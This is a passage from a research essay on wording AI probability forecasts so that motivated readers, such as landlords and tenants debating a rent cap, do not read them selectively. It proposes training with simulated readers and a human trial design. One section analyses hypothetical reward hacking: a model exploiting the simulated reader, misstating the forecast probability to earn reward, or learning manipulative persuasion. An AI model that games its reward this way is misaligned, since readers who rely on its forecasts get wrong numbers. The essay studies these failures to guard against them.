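*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when 12 models imitated 341 people. The models changed their beliefs more than the people did, and 11 of the 12 followed others' opinions more closely than the people did. *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models imitating human motives tend to be too rational and idealistic.

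A simulated landlord with these faults would be too easy to convince. It would move a little towards almost any forecast, so many formats would seem to work, and training would put little pressure on the model to learn better ones. If a simulated partisan were exaggerated, the model might learn to write less clearly for ordinary readers in order to persuade a kind of reader who is very rare.

A developer could reduce both problems by fitting the simulated readers to human data. Real landlords and tenants would state their beliefs and wishes, read forecasts in several formats, and state their beliefs again. The developer would then train a reader model to predict the changes and test it on formats left out of its training data. This takes more work than writing a persona, but Pohl and colleagues' results suggest that knowing people's real starting beliefs matters more than having a detailed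 description of the people. Most existing studies used opinions about policies or arguments, so it is unclear how well models can predict how people misread a probability.

Another option, also untested, relies less on imitating human psychology. One model could act as a campaigner and pick the most misleading short quotation from the text, and a neutral simulated reader could make a forecast from only that quotation. The writing model would be rewarded when the reader's forecast is accurate. A language model can probably find a misleading quotation more easily than it can imitate wishful thinking, and the developer can check that the campaigner has quoted word for word. This would train the model to guard against selective quotation, but not against readers who see the whole forecast and still believe what they like.

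### How the training could go wrong

Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, including tricks that work only on the simulated reader. Band and colleagues had to guard against several. Their simulated reader assigned a probability to each possible answer separately, so a text could have earned a high reward by leading it to give 90% to each of three rival answers, whichever was right. They therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the probabilities did not add up to 100%. Another penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its version at the end of the first stage.

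Likelihood words can also lead to such mistakes. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared models with human ratings of 115 expressions of uncertainty and found large differences. Models often treated "possible" as more confident than people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) also found that models assigned higher probabilities to likelihood expressions than people typically do, with the largest difference for "possible".

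If the simulated reader takes "possible" to mean 50% and people take it to mean 35%, the model will learn to call a 50% chance "possible", and people will underestimate the chance. Numbers mostly avoid this problem. Many of the confidence statements from Band and colleagues' model were percentages, which may be one reason their method worked on human readers. Even so, people's confidence after reading the model's paragraphs correlated with Claude's at only 0.63, compared with 0.89 between different people in a small sample. A developer could train with several different simulated readers and keep another for checking, but readers built on similar models may share mistakes.

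The model might also learn to misstate the forecast. Suppose the landlord always ends up 20 points above the number in the text, while the tenant believes the number as written. If the text gives the actual forecast of 55%, the landlord believes 75%, an error of 20 points. If it gives 45%, the landlord believes 65% and the tenant believes 45%, so each is off by 10 points. Both formulas would reward this misstatement, and readers without the landlord's bias would get the wrong number. The safest solution is to have ordinary software insert the probabilities and let the model choose only the wording, order and comparisons around them.

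Persuasion is harder to rule out. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trained a model to predict which images people would prefer and to explain its reasoning. Part of the reward depended on how strongly a second model favoured the correct image after reading the explanation, which encouraged convincing explanations. This improved the first model's accuracy. But a model trained to convince readers of a forecast may learn techniques that work just as well when the forecast is wrong, such as telling a moving story about a bankrupt builder or claiming that all sensible tenants accept the 55%.

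Defenders of this kind of training could fairly reply that every clear explanation is meant to change beliefs, and that rewarding accuracy at least pushes those beliefs towards the truth. Explanation differs from manipulation in giving readers reasons they can check. A developer could limit the model to facts in the original forecast and penalise emotional appeals.

Training can make a model's answers too short as well as too long. *READ More than What You See* (2026) trained a model to write audio descriptions of videos. When the researchers removed the part of the reward that depended on length, the model began to favour short, generic descriptions. A forecasting model could similarly learn to write bland sentences, because they give motivated readers the least to misinterpret.

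The model could also write too much, adding a comparison or a warning for every mistake a simulated reader makes. Unlike simulated readers, people will not read all of it. The developer could set a word limit and, in some training rounds, show the simulated readers only the headline or the first sentence. The model would then have to put the 55% and the 40% where people are most likely to see them.

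## Testing whether a format resists selective reading

Only an experiment with people can show whether a format leaves landlords and tenants with the same understanding of the rent-cap forecast. Researchers have recently tested several ways of presenting AI answers, but they do not appear to have compared readers who wanted opposite answers.

### Recent trials with AI answers

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about gardening, physics or the dose of a drug. Some answers had no indication of how reliable they were. Others came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a list of sources, or sources and a sentence about how widely accepted the answer was.

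People trusted the answers with percentages least, but the differences between formats were small and disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The level of confidence also mattered little, with high-confidence answers rated 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. In interviews before the experiment, some people took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was right.

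The experiment can't show which format helps people decide when to trust an AI system. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was correct, so readers could ignore the percentage without judging the answers any less accurately.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested people's decisions instead of their trust. In the study, 320 people judged whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change how often people were right. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but much of the increase seems to have come from cases where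 the AI was wrong.

### A trial of the rent-cap forecast

A trial of selective reading needs people who care about the answer. A research team could recruit landlords and tenants in cities that are considering a rent cap, and follow these steps:

1. Each person says whether they want the cap, and how likely they think home building is to fall with it and without it.
2. A computer randomly assigns each person one format of the same forecast.
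3. After the forecast disappears from the screen, they report the probabilities it gave, and then their own.
4. The forecast reappears, and they choose up to 25 consecutive words from it to post in support of their side.
5. A month later, they report from memory what the forecast gave.
6. A second group of undecided residents see one of the chosen quotations each, and estimate the chance of a fall with the cap and without it.

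The forecast itself must be identical for all participants. In *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, a trial registered for September to December 2026, everyone gets the same advice about each photograph, and only the statement about the advice's accuracy varies.

The team should pay people for choosing quotations that persuade the second group, since campaigners also have something to gain from persuading people. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler, 2021) found that an incentive to be believed made people 7.3 percentage points less likely to send a true message. Senders tailored their messages to the recipient's political party, so the second group should be undecided, and everyone in the test should know that.

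Allowing only exact quotations keeps the results easy to score, but campaigners also paraphrase. Some participants could write their own headline instead, as people wrote their own captions in the experiment that asked them to make misleading charts.

### Computing the measures

Suppose the team compares two formats:

- **Words:** "Home building could well fall if the council adopts the cap, and it might fall anyway."
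- **Numbers:** "Home building has a 55% chance of falling if the council adopts the cap and a 40% chance if it does not."

The next table gives invented answers about the chance of a fall with the cap. For simplicity, everyone in a group gives the same answer.

| | Words, landlords | Words, tenants | Numbers, landlords | Numbers, tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the forecast gave | 66% | 50% | 57% | 54% |
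| Reader's own belief | 68% | 46% | 60% | 50% |
| What the forecast gave, recalled a month later | 74% | 44% | 63% | 53% |

The second group's answers depend on which quotation they read. Landlords who saw the forecast in words quote "Home building could well fall if the council adopts the cap". People who read only that sentence estimate a 65% chance of a fall with the cap and 35% without it, a difference of 30 points instead of the correct 15. Tenants quote "it might fall anyway", and their readers estimate 45% with the cap and 42% without it, a difference of 3 points.

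When landlords have seen the numbers, they stop quoting before "and". Their readers estimate 55% and 33%, a difference of 22 points. The tenants quote the whole sentence because they can't find a shorter passage that makes sense. Their readers estimate 54% and 41%, a difference of 13 points.

| Measure | Calculation | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error against the stated probability | Average distance between 55% and what readers say the forecast gave | (11 + 5) / 2 = 8 points | (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5 points |
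| Reader gap | Landlords' average belief minus tenants' average belief | 68 − 46 = 22 points | 60 − 50 = 10 points |
| Second-group error | Average distance from the correct 15-point difference | (15 + 12) / 2 = 13.5 points | (7 + 2) / 2 = 4.5 points |
| Change on delayed recall | Growth in the gap between what landlords and tenants say the forecast gave | 30 − 16 = 14 points | 10 − 3 = 7 points |

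In a real trial, answers within a group will vary, so the team should calculate each person's error before averaging. If half the landlords report 45% and half report 65%, their average of 55% is exactly right even though each landlord is 10 points off.

Asking readers both what the forecast gave and what they believe shows where a gap between groups comes from. With the numbers, landlords and tenants differ by 3 points on what the forecast gave and by 10 points in their beliefs. The other 7 points come from differences in how far they accept the forecast, some of which may be reasonable. With the words, 16 points of the 22-point gap in beliefs come from reading the forecast differently, which a better format could fix more easily.

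Random assignment gives the readers of each format a similar mix of starting beliefs, so the team can compare the two formats without adjusting for those beliefs. The team needs to adjust for them only when estimating the effect of readers' wishes.

How far people move towards a forecast can depend on what they already believed, so it would be a mistake to assume that everyone moves the same fraction of the way. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) analysed 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after an AI recommendation. People with extreme beliefs hardly moved when the recommendation agreed with them, but moved a lot when it contradicted them. People with moderate beliefs made smaller changes.

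### How many comparable selections agree

The team can also check how well a quotation represents all the forecasts that someone could have quoted. Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2020), in *On Detecting Cherry-picked Trendlines*, propose a measure called support for claims that compare two points in a set of data:

support = valid comparisons that agree with the claim / all valid comparisons

In one example, the temperature in Ann Arbor, Michigan, was 66°F on March 15, 2012, and 58°F on August 18. Someone could use these two days to claim that summer was colder than winter. But the claim usually fails if the days are shifted slightly, so its support is low.

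The result depends on which comparisons count as valid. Comparing a summer day in one city with a winter day in another would make no sense, but other cases are less obvious. In 2007, Rudy Giuliani claimed that adoptions in New York City had risen by 65 to 70% when he was mayor. The figure compared 1996–2001 with 1990–1995, although he had taken office in 1994. An expert has to decide which other periods would make a fair comparison.

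Here is how support could work for forecasts. Suppose three AI systems give these chances that building falls with the cap:

| | December | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| System B | 47% | 49% | 45% |
| System C | 51% | 46% | 44% |

In April, the landlords' association writes that "AI sees a growing risk to home building", citing system B's rise from 47% to 49%. Each system allows three comparisons between an earlier and a later month, which makes nine. Only one shows a rise, so the claim's support is 1/9, or 11%. If comparisons between different systems also counted, it would be 5/27, or 19%. The claim that the chance dropped by 2 to 7 points has support of 8/9, or 89%. Asudeh and colleagues also give methods for finding such well-supported claims automatically.

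Lin, Youngmann and colleagues (2022) built a related system for generalisations from data. It also finds counterexamples, which a website could show beside a misleading quotation.

Support cannot detect every kind of cherry-picking. If all nine forecasts put the chance that building will fall with the cap above 50%, the claim that it will probably fall would have 100% support, even if the landlords' association left out the 40% chance that building would fall without the cap. The second group's estimates would reveal that omission.

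### How many readers the trial needs

Suppose individual beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the team wants to detect a reader gap of 5 points. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a gap of that size if it exists, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of readers in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 251

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. The trial therefore needs about 250 landlords and 250 tenants to measure the gap in one format.

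Showing that one format has a smaller gap than another takes more readers, because the comparison involves four averages, each with its own random error. The 2 in the formula therefore becomes a 4. To detect a 5-point difference between the gaps, the trial needs about 500 readers in each of the four groups, or 2,000 in total. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many readers.

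Many format trials are too small for this. Marusich and colleagues had 40 people in each group. With groups that size and the same standard deviation, a trial could reliably detect a difference between two gaps only if it was about 18 points or more. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026), a trial with 454 people, reports a similar limit. Its 41 to 52 people per group were enough to compare formats overall, but not to test whether a format's effect depended on which company's policy people read.

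Adjusting for readers' starting beliefs reduces the number needed. If beliefs before and after reading have a correlation of 0.6, about 320 readers in each group are enough. The delayed recall question increases the number needed. If 30% of readers don't return after a month, the team must start with about 720 in each group, or more than 2,800 in total, to end up with 500 in each. The second group needs its own calculation.

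### Real stakes and assigned ones

The team could avoid the problem of different starting beliefs by assigning stakes at random. For example, it could promise half the participants a bonus if home building falls and the other half a bonus if it doesn't. The two groups would start with similar beliefs on average, so a gap between how they read the forecast would be clear evidence of wishful reading.

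But a small bonus may not produce much wishful reading. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) argues that people do not distort evidence just because a conclusion would be good news for them. In one of its surveys, 65% of participants expected people to distort political evidence in favour of their own party, but many did not expect the same bias on every subject. A format may therefore do well with people who were assigned a stake only because they had little bias to begin with.

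Real landlords and tenants are therefore better for the main trial. The team can measure how strong their wishes are with a method from *The Fake News Effect* (2020). In that experiment, people guessed a number, read a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess, and judged how likely the message was to be true. Because each person thought the answer was equally likely to be above or below their guess, someone without a preference should have found both messages equally believable.

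The rent-cap trial could include such a question about what happened to construction after an earlier cap in another city. If landlords are more inclined than tenants to believe that construction fell by more than they had guessed, their wishes probably affect their judgment. The team could then check whether a format helps the people with the strongest bias.

### Paying for accuracy

Some people give partisan answers they don't believe, and paying for accuracy can reduce this. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, surveyed Americans around the 2024 presidential election and found that paying for accuracy cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' inflation expectations by about 70%. An unpaid trial could therefore greatly exaggerate how differently landlords and tenants understand a forecast.

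Paying people for accurate answers doesn't always make their answers less partisan. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt, 2024) argues that people may sincerely believe claims that suit their side when those claims are new to them. An AI forecast about a new policy is also likely to be new to its readers.

Payment can also hide differences between formats, since people who expect it may read more carefully than usual. If it shrank every gap by 70%, a 5-point difference between formats would become 1.5 points, and the trial would need about 5,600 readers in each group to detect it. A reasonable compromise is to announce the payment after people have read the forecast but before they answer, which gives them a reason to answer sincerely without changing how they read.

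*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows how to pay people for probability estimates. Its participants judged whether images showed a certain type of blood cell, and also saw an AI prediction as either a percentage or a plain answer. A better average Brier score gave them a higher chance of winning a $4 bonus. This gives cautious people less reason to hedge their answers than a payment that varies with the score. For home building, though, nobody could calculate the score until the city published its 2028 figures. The team could pay participants immediately for correctly reporting the forecast, and reward them for stating their beliefs honestly on questions that settle within weeks.

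### Simulated readers

Checking language models against one human experiment isn't enough to justify replacing 2,000 people with them, even though the models would be much cheaper. When Pate and colleagues repeated earlier political experiments, GPT-4o mini matched how people's opinions had changed (up, down or not significantly) in 64% of the comparisons in one experiment but only 17% in another. A team that had checked it only against the first experiment might have trusted it too much.

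A large simulated sample can also give false confidence. With 100,000 simulated landlords, even a tiny difference between formats will be statistically significant, but the result will describe only the model's behavior. Simulated readers could still help a team find confusing sentences before the trial. Before using them to choose a format, the team should show that they rank several formats in the same order as real landlords and tenants do, on more than one topic.

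### What a format costs

A format that narrows the reader gap may still take too long to read or be too unpopular to use. The team should decide before the trial how much extra reading time or loss of comprehension it would accept.

The rent-cap trial should measure reading time from when the forecast appears. Marusich and colleagues found that people took longest to decide after extremely persuasive explanations, but their timer started only when the whole explanation had appeared word by word. It therefore left out the time people spent reading as the text appeared.

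*What large language models know and what people think they know* reports that longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers even when the answers were no more accurate. So if the new format is longer than the old one, the team should also test a version of the old format lengthened with neutral text.

Tests of comprehension need questions with right answers, because people may find a format easy and still misunderstand it. In the experiment by McMahon and colleagues, 300 members of the British public rated a single line of inflation forecasts easier to understand than a fan chart (4.9 against 4.1 out of 7). But about half thought the line showed little uncertainty, when it gave no information about uncertainty. Questions about the rent cap should also cover cause, for example whether the 15-point difference is an estimate of the cap's effect.

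A simple decision can test whether people can use the forecast. Suppose a builder can buy insurance that pays $100,000 if home building in the city falls. The average payment would be $55,000 with the cap and $40,000 without it, so at a price of $48,000 the insurance is worth buying only with the cap. At $60,000, it is not worth buying either way. A landlord who correctly reports 55% but still advises the builder to pay $60,000 has not really accepted the forecast. The team should say that the builder cares only about the average result, because otherwise cautious people may have good reason to pay more.

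A format can also change how much people check an AI's answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing an AI system's uncertainty, from marks on individual words to one rating for the whole answer. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more without helping them find its errors. Showing uncertainty about the relations between parts of an answer led people to click fewer links and make fewer web searches. To measure this kind of checking, the rent-cap trial could record how many people open the full forecast.

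The team could measure willingness to use a format by letting people choose which one they get for their next forecast. If few people choose a format, that should count as a drawback of it, not as evidence that the popular one is better. Journalists should be tested separately, for example by checking whether they keep both probabilities when they write a headline.

Finally, people may respond differently to a format once they know the outcome. In the second part of their study, McMahon and colleagues showed 1,600 people an inflation forecast, then told them how far off it had been. At first, expectations followed the single line slightly more closely than the fan chart. After a miss, expectations moved sharply away from the forecast, but less so among people who had seen the fan chart. A trial that stopped before the miss would have favoured the single line. The rent-cap team could test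 for this by telling some readers that building fell and others that it didn't, making clear that both outcomes are imaginary, and then asking how much they would trust the next forecast.
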